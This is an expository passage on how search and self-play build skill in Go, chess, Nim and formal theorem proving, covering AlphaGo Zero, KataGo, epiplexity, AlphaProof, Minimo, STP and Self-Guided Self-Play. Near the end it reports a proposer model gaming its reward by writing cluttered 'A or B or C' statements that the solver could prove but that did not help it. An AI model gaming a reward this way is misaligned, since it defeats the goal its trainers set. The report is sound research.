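Other games show a similar relation between compute and strength. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating boards. Strength followed a power law in both network size and compute, with similar exponents for the two games. These power laws also gave the best network size for a given amount of compute.

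*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains how such power laws fit with Jones's straight line. If a player's strength is defined as γ = 10^(r/400), where r is its Elo rating, a player with twice its opponent's γ wins two-thirds of the time. If r rises by 500 with every tenfold increase in compute C, γ is proportional to C^1.25. In the game with random numbers, γ is proportional to C.

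All these games are much smaller than full-board Go, and Jones's programs reached perfect play. His rates of 500 points and fifteen to ten may not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which was still far from perfect.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss's team trained a network to play chess without any search of its own. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The team then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, the transformer makes a prediction for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest one.

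The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games, while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

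The network also had help from Stockfish in winning positions. It could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. When the network gave each of its five best moves a chance of winning above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the team used Stockfish to select one of the five.

In the tournament, Stockfish at the setting that had supplied the estimates was rated 412 points above the network, so the network would score about 9 per cent against its teacher. The team don't know whether a larger network would close the gap, and they think this kind of training is unlikely to take a network far beyond its teacher.

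Stockfish needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, about 24 years, to produce the training data. The network doesn't search when it plays because Stockfish has already run millions of searches, and the network can reuse the results in any number of games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

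The bare AlphaGo Zero network benefited from earlier searches in the same way, except that its teacher was AlphaGo Zero itself. That difference is important for exceeding human data because, unlike a fixed teacher, AlphaGo Zero's searches became stronger whenever its network did.

### What the training cost

Each simulation in AlphaGo Zero's search normally requires one evaluation by the network. At the 200 moves per game assumed earlier, the three-day run used about 1.6 trillion evaluations (4.9 million games × 200 moves per game × 1,600 simulations per move).

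KataGo's records suggest the assumption is reasonable. Its main run produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games. It recorded about a quarter of the moves, so games averaged about 230 moves. At that length, the total for AlphaGo Zero would be 1.8 trillion. Both totals are slightly too high, because the program uses the rules alone to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game.

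At 0.4 seconds per search, playing these games one after another would take more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 at the same time to finish in three days.

Almost all the computing power went into search, to produce better examples than the network could have produced alone. The program made roughly 1,100 evaluations in self-play for each of the 1.4 billion positions it trained on, so adjusting the network took little computation by comparison. The 40-day run played six times as many games with a network twice as deep, so it needed about twelve times as much computation.

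KataGo shows how much of this computation was due to the method rather than to Go itself. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo needed 74 GPU-years, while KataGo overtook it after 1.4. To see where the difference came from, he ran two-day training runs that each left out one technique, then calculated how much faster the full version reached the same strength.

| Technique | Specific to Go | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
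| Mixing full and fast searches | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to explore more, then removing the wasted visits from the training target | No | 1.25 |
| Network layers that summarise the entire board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Input features such as ladders, and shortcuts at the end of the game | Yes | 1.55 |

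The factors for the four general techniques multiply to about 3.6 and those for the two specific to Go to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. Wu thinks this underestimates their effect, because several were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages. By Wu's measure, the final network took about 24 times as much computation to run as the first.

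Predicting the score and the owner of each point reduced the computing power needed more than any other single change. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. A map of who owned each point at the end gives the network that information, so it can correct its judgement of the corner after fewer games. The rules determine the map from the final position, so DeepMind could have given it to AlphaGo Zero without using any human games.

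These savings may not transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that Go games are long and that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ in chess. KataGo's developers have also used far more computing power since then to make it stronger. The version that overtook ELF took 513 GPU-days to train, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts the training of later networks at over 15,000.

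### What the network adds

Training a network on one position also changes how it evaluates similar ones, which helps it in positions it has never seen. A table of stored search results would be almost useless in the next game, which soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. Ruoss's chess network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only about 1.3 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. A smaller version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9 per cent.

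Better judgement also reduces the number of positions a program has to examine. In their first paper on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues report that it searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero still won the match because its slower but more accurate network directed the search towards promising moves.

DeepMind tested the network's design separately from the rest of AlphaGo Zero. The team trained four networks on the same collection of self-play games, then gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds per move. The networks differed in two respects:

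- **Layers.** Two used the ordinary convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee. The other two used residual layers, in which each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train.
- **Outputs.** Two designs used separate networks for policy and value, as AlphaGo Lee did. The other two produced both from a single network.

Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. A lead of 600 points corresponds to an expected score of 97 per cent. The combined network predicted professional moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. Computing both outputs at once also left more time for search, but Silver and colleagues consider it more important that the network had to find a description of the position that served both purposes, which made it less likely to fit accidents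 of the training data.

All four networks were trained on the same games, so the difference can't have come from better examples. But a program with the combined residual design generated those games, which may have favoured that design somewhat. Adding these 1,200 points to the 2,130 from search also wouldn't show how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from each, because each part's contribution depends on the others.

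Search depends heavily on the network. In every task except Go, Hamrick's team replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines all moves in order instead of following the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator, and in Sokoban it fell well below that of the policy alone. This was probably because the network's values were least accurate after moves that its policy rarely chose, and breadth-first search examined those moves as readily as the good ones.

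Search could not make up for a network with too little experience. In one experiment, MuZero trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman and was then tested on a different type of maze. Searching with an exact simulator helped a little, especially when MuZero had trained on few mazes, but its scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new type of maze.

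## Whether the knowledge was already in the rules

AlphaGo Zero worked out how to play well from the rules of Go and the game results that follow from them. One could argue that it learned nothing new, because the rules already determine the best move in every position.

A program a page or two long could play Go perfectly from the rules alone if it had enough time. It would play out every possible continuation to the end of the game and then work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if no move does. This method, called minimax, would never finish in practice because each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which makes about 10^172 arrangements. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^154 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

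### Two measures by which computation adds nothing

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than one that contains the whole list.

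A complete list of the best moves in Go would have more entries than the visible universe has atoms, but the short minimax program would eventually print it. By this measure, perfect play contains hardly more information than the rules. Similarly, the complexity of AlphaGo Zero's network can't be much greater than the length of DeepMind's training program, because anyone with that program and the starting value of its random number generator could in principle repeat the training and get the same network.

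Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty instead. Its measure, entropy, extends the formula for the information in a game's result to any uncertain outcome X. In bits, it is

H(X) = average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The rules of Go determine the best move in a position, even if nobody has worked it out, so the move's entropy given the rules is 0.

A theorem called the data processing inequality covers computation in general. Suppose that W is something unknown, X is data about it, and someone computes Y from X alone. Then

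I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Sharpening a photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the camera failed to record.

Both results are correct, but neither accounts for how long a computation takes. Making the number plate easier to read doesn't count as a gain under either result, but a Go player with a few seconds per move needs that kind of help.

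### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite AlphaZero as a case that classical theories of information describe badly. They point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. They propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time.

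Let X be some data, such as a collection of chess games. Consider every program P that can assign a probability to any such data within a time limit T. To describe the data, one can first write down P and then add whatever P's predictions leave open. Let P* be the program that makes the total description shortest:

total length = |P*| + average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

The length of the program, |P*|, is called the epiplexity of the data (from "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that this observer can learn. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer.

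For the alternating digits, epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both close to zero. For a million coin tosses, the time-bounded entropy is a million bits, but the epiplexity is close to zero because the best program gives each result a probability of one half.

A pseudo-random number generator produces new information for such an observer by computation alone. It stretches a short seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The seed determines all the output, so the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe. Its epiplexity is almost zero, because it contains no pattern that a fast program could learn.

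For Go, the definition gives different answers depending on the time limit. With unlimited time, the best program is minimax, which is short. Minimax can't finish in a few seconds per move, so a good program with that limit has to store patterns, such as which groups of stones can survive. On this account, AlphaGo Zero's training used computing time to produce knowledge that was new to any player with less time than minimax requires.

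The account is plausible, but it has little theoretical support. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is extremely slow. Their evidence for larger amounts of structure comes from estimates made with trained networks, on data including cellular automata, human chess games, text and images. None of these estimates is for AlphaZero, and the size of its network doesn't measure epiplexity either, because a network can have many more parameters than it needs for what it has learned.

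### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can try out every possible program, so Finzi's team use neural networks and estimate how much each one has learned. The network predicts each new example before training on it. Its loss is the number of bits it would need to correct the prediction. If Pᵢ is the network before example Zᵢ and P_M is the network at the end of training, then

epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

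This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, so the estimate is large only when a network keeps improving for a long time. Suppose a network trains on 5,000 examples and its loss averages 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits per example over successive thousands. The area above the final loss of 4 is 4,000 + 2,000 + 1,000 = 7,000 bits. On random data the loss would stay at 8 and the area would be zero. On very simple data the loss might fall from 8 to 0 within ten examples, which gives at most 80 bits.

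The method is quick but not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result needn't be an upper limit. The team also uses a stricter method, in which a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. This method counts the bits needed to tell the student which examples the teacher produced, given what the student already predicts. It takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick method and usually gives an estimate several times lower. The two methods mostly agree on which of two similar datasets contains more structure.

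### Simple rules with complicated consequences

The experiments closest to the puzzle about Go use cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, all about equally short. Finzi's team trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

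| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Perfect after a short time | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

The length of a rule is evidently a poor guide to how much a learner can get out of its consequences. Like Go, Rule 54 produces patterns that a network can learn to recognise. In Rule 54, these patterns move along the row and collide.

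In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others also wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, predicting directly worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more. Above a certain amount, writing out the intermediate rows worked better, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. The networks had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, which requires a much shorter program. A Go program with enough computing power could likewise discard everything it had learned about the game and use minimax.

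Limited time can also force a model to learn a procedure that the source of its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues. Finzi's team tested a mathematical version of this. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, then hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, although the program that generated the data contained no such procedure.

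High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. The team trained chess networks on the same human games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to predict and gave a higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the networks trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at solving puzzles.

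### A recipe hidden in the rules of Nim

Nim's rules take a minute to explain, but few people would guess the perfect strategy from them. Two players start with several heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the player to move has 12 choices, and only one lets that player force a win.

A player finds the nim-sum of a position in Nim by writing the heap sizes in binary and adding each column without carrying. Each column gives 1 if it has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

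| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The binary sum is 010, or 2. The player to move wins whenever the sum isn't zero, by making it zero. Here the first player reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, so at least one column then has an odd number of 1s, and the first player can always make every column even again. If the opponent takes the entire heap of 5, for example, the first player reduces the heap of 4 to 1. Two heaps of 1 remain, the opponent takes one, and the first player takes the last counter.

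The mathematician Charles Bouton published this recipe in 1901. It follows from the rules, and minimax finds the same moves. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters give only 120 positions to check, but 50 heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99 counters give about 3 × 10^79, far too many for minimax. A person with pencil and paper can still apply the recipe in a few minutes. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the recipe adds almost no information to the rules, but it lets people play perfectly in games too large for any computer to search.

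Epiplexity doesn't quite capture his achievement either. The recipe is a short, fast program, so perfect Nim has low epiplexity, however long it took someone to think of the recipe. The formal definition limits the time a program can take to run but not the time it takes to find, although estimates from trained networks do count the training. Go may be different, because nobody knows a comparable recipe for it.

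### When self-play doesn't find the pattern

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim to see whether self-play would discover the recipe. They trained it on boards with five, six and seven heaps, where the heaps started with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. Since the binary sum shows who should win from any position, they could check how often the network's value output was right.

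| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90 per cent |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60 per cent |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50 per cent, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's top-ranked move was correct barely more often than a random one. Yet an ordinary computer can solve all 645,120 positions in a few seconds.

The recipe is hard to learn because it depends on whether numbers are odd or even, a property called parity. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd, so a network that overlooks one heap gets the winner wrong every time. In Go, overlooking one stone usually changes the assessment only slightly, so the search can build on even a rough judgement. Early games also give the network wrong labels, because both sides play almost at random and the player who should win often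 loses. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than guessing on parity.

They conclude that such networks have trouble representing parity. But they chose a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, because this type can in principle compute parity, so at least part of the problem must lie in training. The experiments were also small, with 50 to 100 simulations per move. Even when the rules imply a pattern, a self-play program can miss it if its network can't represent the pattern or its training doesn't find it.

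Match results can hide this kind of failure. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player can guarantee a win by taking the entire heap of 2, because every later move removes one heap of 1. A program can become champion by memorising that move, without learning anything about odd and even numbers.

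The chess program Leela Chess Zero has a milder form of the same weakness. In a position that Zhou and Riis describe as equivalent to a small game of Nim, its policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning one 21 per cent. The search corrected the mistake almost immediately because the value output evaluated both moves correctly. Search could not correct the seven-heap Nim program in this way, because its policy and value outputs were both close to guessing.

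### Self-play over all possible programs

AlphaZero could discover only patterns that help in one game. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues asked whether self-play can also discover patterns that help predict text, images or DNA, without training on any of them.

Two networks, a generator and a learner, both start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation, given enough time and memory. A computer runs the programs, which print sequences of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each next byte. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs that are useful to the learner.

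The obvious reward, for sequences that the learner finds hard to predict, doesn't work, because a program can earn it by printing random bytes. Cowsik's team instead reward learning progress. For a sequence y, the reward is

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

The gradient ∇L(y) describes how small changes to the learner's adjustable numbers would affect its error on y. The difference θ_past − θ_now records how those numbers have changed since the halfway point of training so far, and P scales each change. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the products. If the learner had only two numbers and the scaled change was (3, 0), a gradient of (2, 0) would get a reward of 6 and a gradient of (0, 2) would get 0. A sequence the learner has already mastered gets little reward because its gradient is near zero. Random bytes have a large gradient, but they also get little reward because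 it mostly points in directions unrelated to what the learner has been learning.

The table shows how well learners with a million parameters predicted kinds of data they had never trained on. The figures are in bits per byte, and lower is better. A learner that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8.

| Source of the training programs | Web text | Images | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
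| Generator with the learning-progress reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.29 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.50 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.02 |

Random programs in the same language include, in principle, everything the generator could write. But they helped much less than the generator's programs, and predictions improved far more slowly as the team increased the computing power. By round 512 the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which the team found among 164 million random programs. As with Bouton's recipe, the patterns were possible in the language from the start, but finding them took a well-directed search.

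The DNA result also shows how general the learned patterns are. The data has eight symbols because each of the four bases can be uppercase or lowercase. A model that has learned only which eight symbols occur needs 3 bits per symbol, about what training on random programs achieved. Uppercase and lowercase letters tend to come in long runs, and a model that has also learned this needs little more than 2 bits, so a score of 2.29 requires no knowledge of biology.

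With more computing power C, the loss on natural data followed

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computing power reduced the part of the loss above the floor E by about 25 per cent. Earlier studies of networks trained directly on text imply reductions of 10 to 20 per cent. The exponent describes only how quickly the loss approaches its floor, and the researchers expect the floor to be higher without natural data, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that self-play predicts text as well as ordinary training does.

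The title's "zero data" is a slight overstatement. Neither network trained on natural data, but the team chose settings such as the learning rates by checking which ones gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. The image results are less affected, because the tuning didn't use images. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues at the size of modern language models.

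Using knowledge of the target to choose training data can still work better than self-play. Learners trained on sequences from randomly generated grammars, which produce nested phrases like those in language, predicted text and code better than the self-play learners did. The self-play learners did better on images, music, audio and speech.

### What computation can't reveal

To explain their results, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, which many kinds of data share, from contingent information, which depends on how one particular world happens to be. They propose that the loss on natural data follows

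L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the network, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u the amount of universal structure. In this formula C is a constant and no longer stands for computing power. Self-play can increase D_u, but the term with D_c stays fixed and raises the floor. The formula fits the results, but the experiments did not measure the two amounts separately, so it is still a hypothesis.

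The distinction doesn't depend on the formula. A learner can discover by computation that sequences repeat, or that an opening bracket usually has a closing one, but not which city is the capital of Mongolia or what the English word for a sheep is. The data processing inequality applies fully to such facts, so if the programs contain no information about Mongolia, processing their output can't add any.

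Universal structure can still help learners pick up contingent facts from natural data more quickly. When Cowsik's team continued training a self-play learner on recorded sounds, the learner needed 320 million bytes to finish learning, while a network that started from random numbers needed 496 million. The comparison doesn't count the self-play itself, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end.

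In Go, the rules and the score determine perfect play. Human Hanabi players rely on hint conventions that could have been different under the same rules, which helps explain why programs that had practised only with themselves did so poorly with people.

### What Go needs, and why it suits self-play

The table takes away one part of AlphaGo Zero at a time and asks whether unlimited computing power could replace it.

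| Part removed | Effect with realistic computing power | Could unlimited computing power replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A learned model can replace them in the search, as in MuZero, but without access to the real game there is no new experience | No, because the rules define the game |
| Score | Nothing corrects the mistakes that search and training reinforce | No, because no result is better than any other |
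| Search | The finished program's rating falls from 5,185 to 3,055, and training loses its source of better moves | Yes, during play, with a complete table of best moves |
| Network | Earlier programs with tree search and handwritten advice reached only strong amateur level | Yes, with minimax |

The rules and the score determine what good play is, while search and the network make it possible to find it in a reasonable time. The classical measures assume unlimited time, so they count all the knowledge as already present in the rules and the score.

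Go suits this method because it meets five conditions:

1. A computer can simulate it exactly and cheaply.
2. The score needs no judge, because the rules determine the winner.
3. It offers endless tasks of fitting difficulty, because the opponent improves along with the learner. In Cowsik's system the generator has to provide this, and random programs were a poor substitute.
4. Search improves the policy. The Nim program with seven heaps met the other four conditions but got too little help from its search.
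5. The score is the goal itself. A spelling checker can score an essay without a judge, but correct spelling doesn't make a good essay. Cowsik's generator doesn't meet this condition either, because its reward measures progress on artificial sequences, while the researchers wanted better predictions of natural data.

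## Self-play in formal mathematics

Among the tasks people give language models, writing formal proofs is the most like playing a board game. A formal proof uses a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Many researchers use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, which is the statement to prove, and proceeds by steps called tactics. Lean either rejects a tactic as an error or replaces the goal with whatever still needs proof. Suppose the goal is that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals: that the formula holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

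The goals in a proof correspond to the position on the board, and a tactic corresponds to a move. Lean serves as both the simulator and the referee. It checks whether a proof is correct and complete, regardless of how readable or persuasive it is.

But Go also has an opponent, whose moves create new problems. A theorem-proving program needs a supply of statements to prove, and the rules of logic don't provide one. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that a formal system determines whether a proof is correct, but not which statements are worth proving.

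Formal proofs also allow more moves than Go. A Go position never has more than 362 possible moves, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited because a tactic can contain any formula, such as an intermediate claim to prove first. A network can't assign a probability to every tactic, so it has to write them, and a network that started from random numbers would almost never write one that Lean accepts. Developers therefore usually start with a language model already trained on human mathematics.

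### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the method.

AlphaProof learned in four stages:

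1. **Pretraining.** The network first learned from existing text, then from the proofs in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. This taught it which tactics are plausible in a given situation.
2. **Translation.** DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and applied it to about a million of them. A press release from Nature Asia (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, which would be about 80 versions of each problem.
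3. **Search and training.** AlphaProof searched through possible tactics for a proof or a disproof of each statement. Whenever Lean verified one, the network trained on it, which helped it solve harder problems later. This went on for weeks before the Olympiad.
4. **Training on variants.** During the Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem and trained on their proofs until it could solve the original.

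The second stage can tolerate some bad translations. A mistranslated problem differs from the original, but Lean can still check a proof or disproof of it, so the network can learn from it.

The search differs from AlphaZero's in that a tactic can leave several goals, all of which need proofs. If the chances of proving two goals are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of proving both is at most 0.3, so an easy goal can't make up for a hopeless one.

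The fourth stage has no counterpart in AlphaGo Zero, whose network stayed the same during a match. In this stage, the system practises on variants of a problem it can't solve, much as a student might practise on simpler versions. However, according to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a fixed Gemini model wrote the variants, so that part of the system did not improve with practice.

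At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

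The score was at silver-medal level, but the systems did not work under contest conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Nature Asia reports that Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

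AlphaProof used human data at almost every stage, including the text, the Mathlib proofs and the million problems, but it produced the proofs of the translated problems itself. Its use of human data makes it more like the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, than like AlphaGo Zero.

### Starting from the axioms alone

Minimo, a program from Poesia's team, is the closest mathematical counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. Each training run started from random weights and used only the axioms of one domain, either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory.

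Minimo used Peano, a simpler proof system than Lean that lists the steps available at each point, to keep the number of moves finite. It also wrote its own conjectures. Software limited the network to symbols that could still lead to a well-formed statement, so even an untrained network could state a conjecture. The same network then supplied the policy and value for a Monte Carlo tree search for the proof.

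At first, Minimo could prove only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures, which left little to learn from, so it also learned from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it might prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then trained on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this technique, called hindsight relabelling, it ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

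Training lasted five rounds, each with 200 conjectures and up to 1,000 search steps per conjecture. The table shows how many steps the proofs of Minimo's own conjectures took in the early and late rounds.

| Area | Average length, early | Average length, late | Longest, early | Longest, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
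| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems chosen by people that it had not seen in training. The team tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

These are very elementary results, and Minimo's harder conjectures were mostly just longer. In group theory, where e is the element that changes nothing when multiplied, the one with the longest proof was

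if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Replacing (g⁻¹)² with e leaves a product of e's on each side, so the statement amounts to e = e.

Poesia and colleagues attribute this partly to Minimo's lack of a growing library of proven results. Mathematicians prove a result once and then cite it, but Minimo had to start every proof from the axioms, which can make proofs exponentially longer. It could therefore reach longer versions of trivial theorems but not deep ones. The experiment shows that a program can begin to learn mathematics from axioms alone. It used only about 1,000 conjectures in each area, so it doesn't show how far a program could get with AlphaGo Zero's computing power.

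### Programs that set their own problems

Later systems still generate their own problems, but they no longer start from scratch. A proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The proposer is rewarded for problems the solver can learn from, so the two cooperate, unlike opponents in Go.

Dong and Ma (2025) explain in *STP* that a model training on its own correct proofs from a fixed list of theorems soon proves the easier ones and then has almost nothing new to train on. At one point in their experiments, a model that could prove about 11 per cent of the statements in a collection called LeanWorkbook generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of the rest, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

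In STP, a single language model plays both roles. It first trains on libraries of human proofs such as Mathlib. To learn the proposer's role, it is given a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof, and it learns to predict another theorem from the same file that uses the same lemma. The model therefore learns from human work how to get from one theorem to a related one.

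In each round, the proposer writes conjectures related to theorems that the solver has already proved. The solver makes several attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the collection, then trains on the correct proofs. The proposer trains on a conjecture c only if

0 < P(c) ≤ 1/4

where P(c) is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded. If the solver makes 16 attempts, for example, it must succeed between one and four times. The proof must also use the lemma, and further filters remove inelegant conjectures.

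The solver proved at least 47 per cent of the generated conjectures, so it had far more to learn from. In the main run, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, more than twice the previous best of 13.2 per cent. The solver had practised on these statements throughout, so this result measures how much of a fixed list the method could prove, not how well it did on unfamiliar problems.

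On PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, STP proved 8 of 644 with 3,200 attempts at each. Provers have since improved a lot. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Both are agents that work through a proof in many steps using tools, while STP writes a complete proof in one pass.

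*LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics and that its training can become unstable as the problems change.

### When the proposer's problems stop helping

Bailey's team trained a proposer and solver for much longer than earlier researchers had, and the quality of the problems declined. When the reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer learned to write needlessly complicated statements. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of its problems ended in a list of alternatives, such as "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the team's collection. Its conclusions were also almost ten times as long as those in the collection.

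A statement that joins alternatives with "or" is true as long as one of them is, so a proposer can add clutter without making the statement false. The solver could prove more of these statements than before, but they did little to help it with the problems the team wanted it to solve.

The team's remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role. The proposer receives an unsolved problem and writes a simpler, related one, and a guide then scores how useful and how clear the new problem is. All three roles start from the same language model. The proposer's reward is

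R = R_solve × R_guide

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in that round. The guide's score is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide's score is zero.

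Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A harder problem, solved in one of eight attempts, has a reward of 0.875 × 0 = 0 if it ends in a long list of unrelated alternatives.

The team tested the method on 3,323 problems, which ranged from school to undergraduate level. The language model had 7 billion parameters and had already trained extensively on Lean. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every problem, and the main run lasted about 200 rounds. To estimate where progress would stop, the team fitted the curve

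R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

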